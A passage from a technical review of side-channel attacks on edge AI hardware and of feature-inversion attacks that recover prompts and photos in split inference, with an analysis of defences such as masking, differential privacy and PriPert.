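The percentage does not account for the difficulty of identifying connections between non-adjacent layers. In many models, a layer takes input from an earlier layer as well as from the one just before it, and the trace often does not show which earlier layer. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess these connections from knowledge of similar models. That assumption is fair for the well-known public designs that many edge devices run, but the attacker could probably have guessed much of the rest of such a design without the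 trace.

### Output words and prompts

An attacker trying to steal a model's weights can run the model millions of times because the weights never change, but one trying to steal a conversation has only one chance at each token. Alhalawani and colleagues dealt with this by doing the repetitive work in advance, on recordings for which they already knew the answer.

They focused on the last step of producing a token. By then, Llama 3.2 1B has condensed the preceding text into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a large matrix to score each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. On the Raspberry Pi, this multiplication takes about 22 milliseconds, long enough to leave a detailed trace.

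The team made the model output 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", about 2,400 times each. It converted every trace into a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time, and trained an image classifier on the pictures. The classifier identified the right word 97.2 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent of the time when trained on only 250 traces per word. Networks given the raw signal did little better than chance.

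This kind of classifier can only output one of its 50 words. The team therefore trained a second network to estimate the hidden state, from which anyone with the public weights can calculate scores for the whole vocabulary. It identified 94.3 per cent of the words it had trained on. For 25 words outside the training set, the version that generalised best never ranked the right word in its top five, but ranked it in its top 100 in 67 per cent of cases. Another version, given the unseen word "clinic", produced related words such as "doctor" and "patient". An eavesdropper could learn from such output that someone is discussing their health, but could not read the conversation.

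The same hidden state also depends on the prompt, so the team trained a language model to turn estimated states back into prompts. In 1,024 tests, the reconstruction contained the secret keyword 88.7 per cent of the time. However, every prompt asked the model to say a greeting followed by the keyword, and the state was taken when the model was producing that keyword. The result is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could reconstruct a long question whose answer uses different words.

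The test conditions also made the attack easier. The team fixed the processor's speed, used an electrical signal from the board to mark when the final step began, and drew its training and test traces from the same collection. A real attacker would face a processor that changes speed and a probe in a slightly different place each day. Alhalawani and colleagues think that better equipment and more varied training traces could overcome this, which is plausible but untested.

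Users of models other than language models are exposed too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues describe an electromagnetic attack that recovers the inputs of models on Google's Edge TPU. They note that such devices often process medical images and biometric data.

### Why a model is harder to extract than a key

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, takes BarraCUDA as evidence that even closed commercial software for graphics processors is susceptible. That is right for the first layers of a model, but it is unclear whether the method can reach the remaining layers. The most sceptical answer is in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which three members of the BarraCUDA team helped write.

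In that study, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, gave an imaginary attacker perfect equipment. They simulated the attack on a computer and supplied the exact number of bits that changed at every step, with no noise at all. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal the full key of AES, the standard encryption method. Neural networks needed far more:

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
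|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so depth explains why ResNet-18 is harder to recover. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to recover the second layer approximately, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attempt on ResNet-18 failed after more than $5,000 worth of computing.

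These figures are for approximate copies. Even 150,000 perfect traces did not yield every weight of the eight-layer network exactly, for two reasons.

One difficulty is that rounding can hide the difference between two weights. Most of these models use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which become more widely spaced as they grow. Just above 8, the available numbers are 8.0078, 8.0156 and so on. Suppose the running sum is 8, the input is 0.01 and the candidate weights are 0.5 and its nearest neighbour, about 0.5005. The products are 0.005 and 0.005005, and adding either to 8 gives 8.0078 after rounding. Both weights produce the same bit changes, so this measurement cannot distinguish them. Neighbouring candidates gave the same result for about a quarter of inputs at the first weight in a sum, about half at the second and nearly all towards the end of a long sum. Cipher designers, by contrast,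 make sure that a small change in the key spreads through the whole result.

The other reason is that the data become more alike as they pass through the model. Correlation analysis needs inputs that vary, but a classifier is meant to ignore the differences between one cat and another. Many features in deep layers are zero for almost every picture, and a weight whose input is always zero never affects the sum, so it leaves no trace in the measurements. Using real photographs as inputs, instead of the random numbers common in earlier attacks, helped considerably in the deep layers, as did choosing, for each weight, the part of the picture where its inputs varied most.

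Rounding also explains why an approximate copy is much easier to steal than an exact one. If two weights give the same sum after rounding, a copy with the wrong one gives the same answer. When Qaiss and colleagues introduced a tiny error into one weight, more than 80 per cent of the running sums were correct again within a few additions. Many layers also replace negative numbers with zero, which erases any error in how negative they were. An AES key with one wrong bit is useless, but a stolen model with thousands of slightly wrong weights can still work and can still be used to develop adversarial inputs.

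Even a partial copy of a model is useful to an attacker, who can keep the early layers and train the rest. This takes less data than training from scratch, and adversarial inputs made with the resulting model fool the original more often.

Noise makes copying a network harder. The team measured noise on the same scale as the signal, which cannot exceed 16 because the running sum has only 16 bits. At a noise level of 4, copying the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At a level of 16, 800,000 traces were not enough. The team had to set the noise level to about 850 for the simulation to match the results of the BarraCUDA experiment.

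BarraCUDA had also used a network with random weights, and its analysis supplied the correct earlier values at each step so that one mistake could not cause another. With the same help and 12.24 million simulated traces, Qaiss and colleagues recovered about 86 per cent of the first layer's weights exactly and 76 per cent of the second's. For a trained network without that help, they recovered 34 per cent and under 2 per cent.

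This is strong evidence that a patient hobbyist with a probe cannot copy a modern model. It is weaker evidence about small edge devices, because the simulation covered only floating-point models and edge devices often use quantised models with whole-number weights. Google's Edge TPU accepts only quantised models. Whole-number addition does not have the rounding problem, and Qaiss and colleagues concede that such models may be easier to attack. The loss of variety in deep layers would remain an obstacle, as would the need to guess several weights at once on some chips.

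### Countermeasures

The Kraken team says a metal enclosure would stop the long-range attack. It would also make casual eavesdropping harder, but it does little against the device's owner, who can open it, so protecting against owners requires changing the computation.

Shuffling performs the multiplications in a different random order each time, so the attacker no longer knows which moment in the trace belongs to which weight. Masking hides the numbers themselves. Before each run, the device picks a random number *r* and splits the weight *w* into two parts, *r* and *w* − *r*. It multiplies each part by the input separately, and the results still add up to the right answer:

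*r* · *x* + (*w* − *r*) · *x* = *w* · *x*.

Each part is different on every run, so the bit changes it causes have no stable relation to *w*, and the attacker's predictions stop matching the signal. But the device must do at least twice as many multiplications, and steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero are awkward because they depend on the complete sum, which the device must not reassemble in unmasked form. An attacker can also combine measurements of both parts, though this takes many more traces. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest that masking might also protect the final step of a language model, but they did not build or test it.

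Horvath and colleagues propose a defense with less overhead in the BarraCUDA paper. The chip normally starts each sum at zero and adds a constant called the bias at the end. If it starts with the bias instead, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which squares the number of candidates. This works for their 16-bit models but not for the 8-bit ones, which store the bias in a different format.

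These defences are little use on existing Edge TPUs, because the chip does not allow developers to reorder its arithmetic or add the instructions that masking needs. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that works on the existing chip by changing how developers train the model. Developers train several versions of every layer, with weights that are as different as possible but give nearly the same answers in any combination. The device then picks a version of each layer at random for every input. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 59,049 possible models, so an attacker who averages over many traces mixes measurements of different weights.

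The chip cannot select one version and skip the others while running. For the convolutional layers common in vision models, it therefore computes every version in random order and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions, so three versions need roughly three times the convolution work of one. Accuracy changed by less than one per cent.

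The retrofit team measured the benefit with a standard leakage test, which compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs and divides the difference between their averages by the statistical uncertainty in that difference. A score above 4.5 counts as a leak. With the most varied weights, most but not all of the network scored below that threshold. The defence makes the signal more variable but leaves its average unchanged, so an attacker can compensate by recording more traces, and four times as many would double the score.

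## What can a server recover from the features a device sends?

A server that has the weights of the device's layers can often recover nearly every word of a text prompt from the features. It can usually produce a recognisable picture from the features of a photo, although the attacker's software has to invent some of the detail. Keeping the weights secret makes both attacks harder, but a server that can run the layers on inputs it chooses can often succeed without the weights.

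### Undoing a single layer

Suppose the input is two numbers, *a* and *b*. The device multiplies them by the weights

*W* = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

and sends the features (5, 3). A server that knows *W* can write down two equations:

2*a* + *b* = 5
*a* + *b* = 3

Subtracting the second from the first gives *a* = 2, so *b* = 1. The input must have been (2, 1).

A server that does not know *W* can work it out by running the layer on inputs of its choice. The input (1, 0) produces (2, 1), which is the first column of *W*, and (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is the second.

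Real models add steps that lose information. Most layers apply a nonlinear function after the multiplication. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs (−2, 1) and (−1, −1) give (−3, −1) and (−3, −2), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). Vision models also use pooling, which keeps only the largest or the average of several neighbouring values. If the device sent only the larger of its two features, the server would receive 5 whether the input was (2, 1) or (1, 3). Each further layer can lose more information, and it also complicates the equations, which eventually become impossible to solve directly.

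This protects the user less than one might expect, because the server knows something about what real inputs look like. If it knows that the input was either (2, 1) or (4, 0), the single number 5 identifies the input as (2, 1), since (4, 0) would have given 8. Similarly, the server knows that a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and that photos have edges, textures and familiar objects. Wu and colleagues also found that the features of a text are far larger than the text itself, so they have plenty of room for the original words.

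### Recovering the input by searching

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, describe split inference for language models as follows. The model is a chain of *Q* blocks, *L*₁ to *L*_Q, each consisting of a few layers. The device keeps the first *k* blocks, which together compute

*F*(*x*) = *L*ₖ(… *L*₂(*L*₁(*x*)) …).

It sends the features *h* = *F*(*x*), and the server runs blocks *k* + 1 to *Q*. The server wants *x* but has only *h*. If it knows *F*, it can look for the input whose features best match the ones it received:

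*x̂* = the *x* that minimises Dist(*F*(*x*), *h*),

where Dist is any measure of the difference between two sets of features. The search starts with a random guess. The server runs the guess through its own copy of the device's layers, measures the mismatch, calculates how a small change to each number in the guess would affect that mismatch, and adjusts the guess accordingly. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The user notices nothing, because an honest-but-curious server can do all this after it has returned the correct answer.

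### Text prompts

This method is difficult to apply to text because a token cannot be changed by a small amount. Trying every possible prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, gets around this by searching over embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. It starts with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and adjusts them all together for 2,000 steps. It then replaces each adjusted embedding with the token whose real embedding is nearest. This replacement can correct small errors, since a slightly wrong embedding is usually still nearest to the right token's embedding.

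The team tested the attack on general questions averaging 36 tokens and on patients' messages to doctors averaging 112 tokens. The device ran the first five blocks, and the server knew all the weights. The six Qwen3 models tested ranged from 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights. ActInv recovered about 98.5 per cent of the original tokens for the smallest and more than 99 per cent for the other five. It also almost always recovered the correct word order. The worst result was 92 per cent, for the smallest model in another family, Falcon3, and even that would expose most of the private details in a medical question.

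Keeping more blocks on the device weakens the attack somewhat. The evidence comes only from tests on the smallest Qwen3 model with half of the features set to zero, which is itself a possible defence. Without the zeroing, the attack was too successful for differences to show clearly.

| Blocks on the device | Tokens recovered, general questions | Tokens recovered, medical messages |
|---|---|---|
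| 2 | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 91% | 95% |
| 5 | 86% | 91% |
| 6 | 77% | 85% |
| 7 | 70% | 76% |

These figures therefore exaggerate the benefit of depth alone. At five blocks, the same attack on the same model recovered 98 to 99 per cent of tokens when the features were intact. Fan and Wang suggest that recovery declines with depth because deeper blocks discard information and because a longer chain of blocks makes the search harder. Only the first is lasting protection, because a better search method could overcome the second.

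The attack took 7.2 minutes per prompt for Qwen3-8B on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, so one card could process 200 prompts a day. That is too slow for an operator to read every customer's messages, but an operator could easily read those of a few chosen people. Two earlier attacks that also search over embeddings recovered 88 and 98 per cent of tokens on the same task and took slightly longer.

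ActInv targets only the prompt, since the server normally has the reply already.

### Why the words are still there

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the features of a typical language model almost surely identify the prompt. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns the features at the prompt's last token after the final layer, written *r*(*s*; *θ*) for a prompt *s* and weights *θ*. If the weights start out random and training consists of any finite number of ordinary gradient steps (with step sizes between 0 and 1), then with probability one

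*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*; *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s*′; *θ*)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The proof has five steps:

1. Take two different prompts and define *g*(*θ*) as the squared distance between their features. The prompts collide, meaning they produce identical features, only if *g*(*θ*) = 0.
2. If the model uses smooth nonlinear functions, *g* is real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, *x*² + *y*² − 1 is zero on a circle, and the circle's line covers none of the area of the plane.
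3. *g* is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that give the two prompts different features.
4. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of landing exactly where the prompts collide, just as a random point in the plane has zero probability of landing exactly on the circle.
5. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto a set with no volume, apart from exceptions that themselves have zero probability. The result therefore survives training. Since there are finitely many prompts, it holds for every pair at once.

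The theorem is consistent with the example in which ReLU merged two inputs. It does not cover ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, and many language models use smoother functions. The theorem also applies only to prompts, which form a finite set of isolated points. A layer may merge many other lists of numbers without merging any two that come from real prompts.

Nikolaou and colleagues used this result to build an attack, SipIt, which recovers a prompt one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c* and the prompt is "*a b*". The features at the first position depend only on the first token, so the attacker computes them for *a*, *b* and *c* and finds that those for *a* match the features the device sent. The attacker then tries "*a a*", "*a b*" and "*a c*" and finds that "*a b*" matches at the second position. A prompt of *T* tokens needs at most *T* times the vocabulary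 size in trials, and using gradients to choose candidates reduces this number greatly. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds each on average.

SipIt is slower than ActInv on larger models. When Fan and Wang compared the two on Qwen3-8B, they cut the prompts to a tenth of their length to keep SipIt's running time manageable. Both recovered more than 99 per cent of the tokens, SipIt in 4.9 minutes and ActInv in 0.8 minutes.

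Fan and Wang overstate their result when they say that ActInv inherits the guarantee of exact recovery. ActInv searches over all possible lists of numbers, and the theorem does not cover the many that correspond to no token. The search can also stop before it reaches a perfect match, which may be why it missed 8 per cent of the tokens on the smallest Falcon3 model.

### What the theorem leaves open

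The theorem guarantees that two prompts never have exactly the same features, but their features could still be extremely close, which matters when someone adds noise or compresses them. SipIt is guaranteed to work only if the noise is smaller than half the gap between the closest candidates. If one token gives a feature of 1.0 and another gives 1.4, the attacker can tolerate any error below 0.2. An error of 0.3 could change the first token's feature to 1.3, and the attacker would then choose the wrong token. Rounding both features to the nearest whole number would make them identical.

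Nikolaou and colleagues measured the gaps by comparing 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also stored each weight of two models in four bits and still recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts. This is good evidence that ordinary quantisation does not protect prompts. It is weaker evidence about a device that compresses its features before sending them, because the weights were rounded in this test, not the features.

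The theorem also implies that the last token's features alone determine the entire prompt, but nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from them. SipIt needs the features at every position. This requirement offers little protection in split inference, because the device normally sends them all.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company that stores or transmits features is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties. The evidence supports this conclusion for uncompressed features that cover the whole prompt.

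### Photos

Unlike text, a photo usually cannot be recovered pixel for pixel from its features. A network that recognises dogs does not need to preserve the position of each hair, so many slightly different photos can produce the same features. An attacker who averages those photos gets a blur. Newer attacks use an image generator to fill in plausible detail.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, built an attack of this kind, FIA-Flow, that does not require the device's weights. The attacker runs up to 4,096 pictures through the device's layers, records the features and trains a reconstruction model on the pairs. The model works in three stages:

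1. One network translates the features into the compressed format that an image generator uses internally. Decoding this directly would give a blurred picture.
2. A second network, adapted from the public image generator Stable Diffusion, shifts the result towards what real photos look like.
3. A ready-made decoder turns it into a picture.

Once trained, the model needs only one pass per photo, so an operator could apply it to a stream of images, whereas ActInv has to start a new search for each prompt.

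The team tested FIA-Flow on 1,000 new photos by asking an image classifier to name the main object in each reconstruction. When the features came from an early layer of ResNet-50, a common vision model, the classifier was right 71 per cent of the time. The figure was still 70 per cent for features from a little over halfway through the network, but fell to 37 per cent in the last group of layers. Keeping a few more layers on the device would therefore have given almost no extra protection. Running nearly the whole network there would have protected the photos more, but would have left little reason to use a server.

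With only 128 training pairs, the classifier still recognised 28 per cent of the reconstructions from the last group of layers. The best of the older attacks reached 27 per cent there, even though it had access to all the model's weights. For photos, general knowledge of what pictures look like can evidently help an attacker more than access to the model.

The classifier's score measures whether the attacker learns that a photo contains a dog or a wireless router, but not whether a reconstructed face belongs to the right person.

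### Inversion as a service

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that a camera's owner might want this kind of reconstruction. If the camera sends only features to a server that detects intruders, a guard who receives an alert has no picture to check. Reconstruction would provide one, and the server could also run other vision models on it without any change to the camera.

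To represent the uncertainty, the method uses one network to estimate the average of all the images that fit the features and how much those images differ in each part of the picture. It then draws a random starting point from that range, and a second network refines it in about 20 steps, using the features at each step. A different random draw gives a different picture for the same features.

The team trained the method on 68,410 pairs and tested it on five modern vision networks. A vision-language model compared descriptions of the original and reconstructed pictures and matched their main objects in 72 to 75 per cent of cases. FIA-Flow or a simpler version of it reproduced the original pixels more closely on every network, but Perera and colleagues produced more realistic pictures, and other vision models could extract more information from them. The tests used general photos at 512 by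 512 pixels, so the method's accuracy on medical scans or street scenes is unknown.

A sharp reconstruction is therefore poor evidence of fine detail. The guard could rely on it to confirm that a person is at the gate, but the software may have made up the number plate on the car behind. For the people being filmed, the server's new abilities are the larger concern. A company that promises to send only features for detecting intruders could later use them to analyse what people are wearing or doing, without changing what the camera sends.

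### When a failed attack looks like privacy

In *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference*, Liwang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested inversion on a working split-inference system built from Raspberry Pi computers. They used a basic search with known weights to reconstruct ten small pictures from the features of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The reconstructions' structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals, where 1 means identical, was 0.41 at the first layer, mostly between 0.15 and 0.19 in deeper layers, and 0.13 at the output.

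Liwang and colleagues take this as support for splitting the model at a deeper layer, and their scheduling system lets each user set a limit on acceptable leakage. However, the low similarity one convolution after the first layer does not show that the information was gone, because the search had failed to find an input with the right features. The mismatch between the reconstruction's features and the observed ones was still 0.86, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the two are unrelated. FIA-Flow obtained recognisable pictures from much deeper in a similar network.

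At the output, the search found a picture that fit the features almost perfectly, with a mismatch below 0.001, yet this picture was the least accurate of all. The features at that point had therefore lost information needed to recover the original.

The attack also combined features from several layers, which raised similarity by 12 per cent on average. An ordinary server receives features from only one layer, so the test gave the attacker more information than it would normally have. But the reconstruction method was much too weak, and a system that sets privacy limits from such scores could choose a split that a better attack would defeat.

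### Prompts passed between several devices

A dishonest participant in a chain of devices can submit its own prompts and learn from them before attacking other users' prompts. Petals, a public system for sharing large models among volunteers, allows this because the same participant can both run layers and submit prompts.

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) presents a simple attack that exploits how features depend on tokens. The features at each position depend mostly on the latest token, although in principle they depend on all the tokens up to that point. Luo, Yu and Xiao compared a sentence about a dog sitting on the floor with the same sentence about a cat. After one layer, the features differed greatly at the changed word and only slightly at the words after it. The features of any given token therefore form a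 cluster, whatever text comes before it.

This turns reconstruction into classification. The attacker trains a small network to name the token from the features at its position, and about 200 examples of each token are enough. Prompts can be any length, and an error in one word does not spread to the next. The team tried the idea with three levels of resources:

- An attacker with unlimited queries and sample text similar to the victim's recovered more than 90 per cent of tokens.
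- With sample text of a different kind, accuracy at a late layer of GPT-2 fell from 98 to 61 per cent, because about a quarter of the victim's vocabulary never appeared in the sample. The attacker fixed this by inserting the missing tokens at random places in other text, which brought accuracy back above 90 per cent.
- With no sample text and as little as one query per token in the vocabulary, the attacker labelled the features that clearly matched a known example, used those labels to train a classifier, and had a language model guess the remaining gaps. This usually recovered more than half of the tokens.

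Early layers leaked more than late ones in the models tested, which included Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. The method may not work equally well on every model, though. Fan and Wang ran the unlimited-query version against Qwen3-8B and recovered 43 per cent of tokens, less than half of what their own attack recovered using the model's weights.

To recover a picture from a prompt, a helper must first separate the picture's features from those of the text. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* separates them using the markers that many models place before and after each picture. The features of these markers hardly change from one prompt to another, so a helper can learn them from its own prompt and then take everything between them in another user's prompt. This method found all the picture's features in Gemma 3, Phi 4 and Qwen 2.5 VL at every layer tested,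 and at least 92 per cent of them in Llama 4 Scout.

The same work then reconstructs the picture in one of two ways, depending on the layer. In early layers, the features at each position mostly describe one patch of the picture, so a small network can rebuild the patches separately and join them. In deeper layers, information about each patch has spread to other positions, so the attacker condenses all the features into a summary of the picture's content and has an image generator draw something that fits it. The generated picture may show the right kind of scene without being an accurate copy.

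### If the device's layers are secret

These attacks make very different assumptions about what the attacker has.

| Attack | Target | Needs the device's weights | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActInv | Text | Yes | Minutes of computing per prompt |
| SipIt | Text | Yes | Nearly exact features at every position |
| Liwang and colleagues | Photos | Yes | Features from several layers |
| FIA-Flow | Photos | No | 128 to 4,096 pictures with their features |
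| Perera and colleagues | Photos | No | 68,410 pictures with their features |
| Luo and colleagues | Text | No | At least one query for each token in the vocabulary |
| *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks* | Photos in prompts | No | The ability to submit pictures, and a collection of similar ones |

*Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks* calls the white-box assumption unrealistic for ordinary participants, who cannot host an entire large model. This objection is reasonable for a participant near the end of a long chain that runs a proprietary model. It is weaker for a participant near the beginning, because ActInv needs only the layers before the attacker's own, and anyone can download those if the model is public.

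The white-box assumption is usually realistic for an edge server. In the commercial arrangement that Fan and Wang describe, the company that runs the server also owns the model and supplied the device's layers, so it knows those layers even if they are secret from competitors.

The device's layers could be secret from the server if a different company made them or the customer had trained them further. The server's operator could then no longer run ActInv or SipIt directly. But if the app is publicly available, the operator can buy a phone, feed it known prompts or pictures, and collect the matching features. Attacks that work without the weights need only these pairs. The operator may also be able to copy the layers from the phone's storage or memory and then use a white-box attack.

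Secrecy protects inputs only when outsiders can neither copy nor run the layers. A hospital that trains its own first layers and keeps them on its own locked machines might meet that condition. None of these attacks would work there as published, since even the version by Luo and colleagues that needs the fewest queried tokens needs tens of thousands. The operator might still collect some matching pairs by guessing inputs, for instance if the hospital's software begins every request with the same instruction. How much an attacker could recover from a few such pairs is an open question.

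## Can features be disguised without spoiling the answer?

A device can partly disguise its features from the server that uses them, but the disguises tested so far leave much of the input recoverable, make the answers worse, or do both. Hiding features from an eavesdropper is much easier because the eavesdropper does not have to produce an answer from them. Ordinary encryption is enough when the features are sent as bits, but the analogue signals in some 6G proposals need other protection.

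### What a guarantee against the server costs

The simplest disguise is random noise, and differential privacy offers a way to calculate how much a device needs. Treat the features as a list of numbers *f*, and let *M* be the procedure that adds the noise. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*f*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*f′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

for any two lists of features *f* and *f′* and any set *S* of possible messages. A small ε means that the server would receive almost any message about equally often from either input, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

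Take ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, a server that thought two photos equally likely before the message arrived can be only about 62 per cent sure afterwards. The device works out the noise as follows:

1. It clips the features. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and the device scales down any list longer than 1 until its length is exactly 1.
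2. It finds the largest possible difference between two inputs. Clipped lists can point in opposite directions, like (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ by at most 2.
3. It adds a separate random number to each feature, drawn from a bell curve. The standard formula for this Gaussian mechanism gives a standard deviation of (2/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), which is 4 × 4.85, or about 19.4.

This noise is far larger than the features. No feature in a clipped list can exceed 1, and in a list of 2,048 features a typical one is about 0.02. The noise as a whole would have a length of about 880, compared with 1 for the features.

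The privacy guarantee limits the accuracy of the answer, whatever kind of noise is used. If the server can identify which of two photos it received with at most 62 per cent accuracy, it cannot tell a cat from a dog more reliably than that. Getting useful answers from one device therefore requires accepting a larger ε or protecting less than the whole input. The guarantee also weakens with each message about the same input. By the simplest accounting, ten messages at ε = 0.5 each add up to an ε of 5.

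### Sharing the noise among several devices

The noise reduces accuracy less when there are fewer features to disguise and more devices observing the same object. Seif, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Inference over Wireless Channels with Feature Differential Privacy*, used both effects in a simulated system of 12 cameras placed around an object. The cameras ran nearly all of an image classifier, and the server combined their features and ran the last step to identify the object.

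Each camera could compress its features from 25,088 numbers to 784 before adding noise. With the same noise on each number, this makes the noise vector about 5.7 times shorter. The cameras then transmitted simultaneously, so their radio signals added up in the air and the server received only the total. Each camera's noise therefore helped hide the other cameras' features. If the total needs noise of 19.4, each of 12 cameras has to add only 19.4/√12, or about 5.6. When the signals are added, the cameras' views of the object reinforce one another and their random noise partly cancels.

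The classifier chose among 40 kinds of object, so guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

| ε | Most that one camera's features can change the odds of a message | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.98 | About 54 times | 50.5% |
| 6.31 | About 550 times | 73.9% |
| 10 | About 22,000 times | 82.8% |

Accuracy at the strictest setting rose to 56.1 per cent when cameras with uncertain predictions sent nothing. But the fact that a camera sent nothing also reveals something about its picture, so this version leaks more.

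A differential privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, which is its main advantage over the other methods here. At these settings, though, the guarantee is very weak. The usual proof of the noise formula applies only when ε is below 1, so larger values need a more exact calculation. The guarantee also covers only one camera's contribution, so it does not hide a person whom all 12 cameras are filming.

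Pooling also depends on the other participants. If one camera leaves out its noise undetected, everyone's protection weakens. A server with enough antennas might also separate the signals that were supposed to arrive only as a sum. Seif and colleagues assumed a server with one antenna.

Noise in the radio channel can replace some of the deliberate noise. The squares of independent noise levels add, so if a receiver already contributes noise of 10, the device needs to add only √(19.4² − 10²), or about 16.6, to reach 19.4. This saves transmission power, but if the noise comes from the server's own receiver, accuracy does not improve because the total noise is the same. The device also has to trust that the receiver is as noisy as its owner says.

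Seif, Egan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware Private Inference over Wireless Channels*, included channel noise in a calculation of how well an outsider could reconstruct one device's features. If the signal arrives at full strength, *D* is the greatest length the compressed features can have and *N* is the total noise energy (the expected sum of the squared noise values), the attacker's average squared error in the worst case is at least

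*N* · *D*² / (*D*² + *N*).

With *D* = 1 and *N* = 1, the error is at least 0.5, halfway between perfect reconstruction and the error from always guessing zero. Compression helped accuracy when the noise was heavy but began to hurt it at an ε of about 10, where losing detail mattered more than avoiding noise.

The formula offers limited reassurance because it describes the features that are hardest to reconstruct, and others may be easier. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker with additional data or knowledge of the input's structure could do better, and the successful attacks on photos and prompts depend on such knowledge. The paper provides theory and simulated accuracy results but does not test the bound against a reconstruction attack.

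### Noise and deletion against a real attack

Most practical defences have no mathematical guarantee, so their value depends on how well they withstand attacks. Fan and Wang tested several against ActInv, their attack that reconstructs text prompts. They measured precision, the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct, and had GPT-4o grade the model's answers from 0 to 4 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness.

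These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B on general questions:

| Defence | Attacker's precision | Average grade of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very slight noise (0.0001) | 99.8% | 3.16 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 |
| Noise of 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Delete the smallest 50% of features | 92.9% | 2.36 |
| Delete the smallest 70% of features | 69.6% | 1.84 |
| PriPert, deleting 50% | 37.3% | 2.92 |
| PriPert, deleting 70% | 18.0% | 2.63 |

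Simple noise barely hid the prompt at a level of 0.1 and ruined the answers at 1. On another small model, Falcon3-1B, noise of 1 damaged the answers without hiding the prompt. The answers' average grade fell to 0.53, and 79 per cent of the attacker's tokens were still correct. Deleting the smallest features, known as sparsification, damaged the answers long before it hid the prompt.

PriPert, Fan and Wang's own defence, did much better by changing the features in ways that distort the reconstruction more for the same amount of noise. Suppose a layer turns the input (*a*, *b*) into the features (*a*, *b*/10). Adding 0.1 to the first feature makes the reconstructed *a* wrong by 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the second makes *b* wrong by 1, because an attacker recovers *b* by multiplying that feature by ten.

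PriPert estimates these sensitivities for each prompt and looks for the change of a given size that would mislead an attacker most. It needs only the device's own layers, so the server's can stay secret. The version that worked best uses the sensitivities to decide which features to keep and sets the rest to zero, without adding noise. Adding small, targeted noise gave less protection, perhaps because it left most of the plus and minus signs unchanged.

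The drop in answer quality varied considerably between models. For Qwen3-30B, increasing the share of features deleted from 10 per cent to half reduced the grade for accuracy and completeness from 3.75 to 2.73, while the attacker's precision remained at 48 per cent. For Falcon3-1B, the same change halved the average grade, from 2.38 to 1.19. Medical messages were harder to protect than general questions, and Fan and Wang suggest this is because specialist words have few near neighbours to be confused with. With half the features deleted, a patient using PriPert on the smallest Qwen3 model would still expose about 36 per cent of the message's tokens, which could easily include the name of a disease.

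PriPert also needs extra computation. Processing 1,000 tokens took 4.4 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with about one second for simple noise. Protecting only sensitive words, such as names, could reduce this to about 1.2 seconds, but the device would first have to identify them. These figures don't measure processing time on a phone.

### The attacker who knows about the deletions

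The zeros that PriPert leaves in place of deleted features pull ActInv's search towards the wrong prompt. Fan and Wang argue that ActInv already adapts to PriPert because it compares the angle between two lists of features, which they say ignores zeros, but zeros do affect that angle. Suppose the true features are (3, 4) and PriPert deletes the second, so the server receives (3, 0). The correct prompt produces (3, 4), whose similarity to (3, 0) is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A wrong prompt that produced (3, 0) would score 1.

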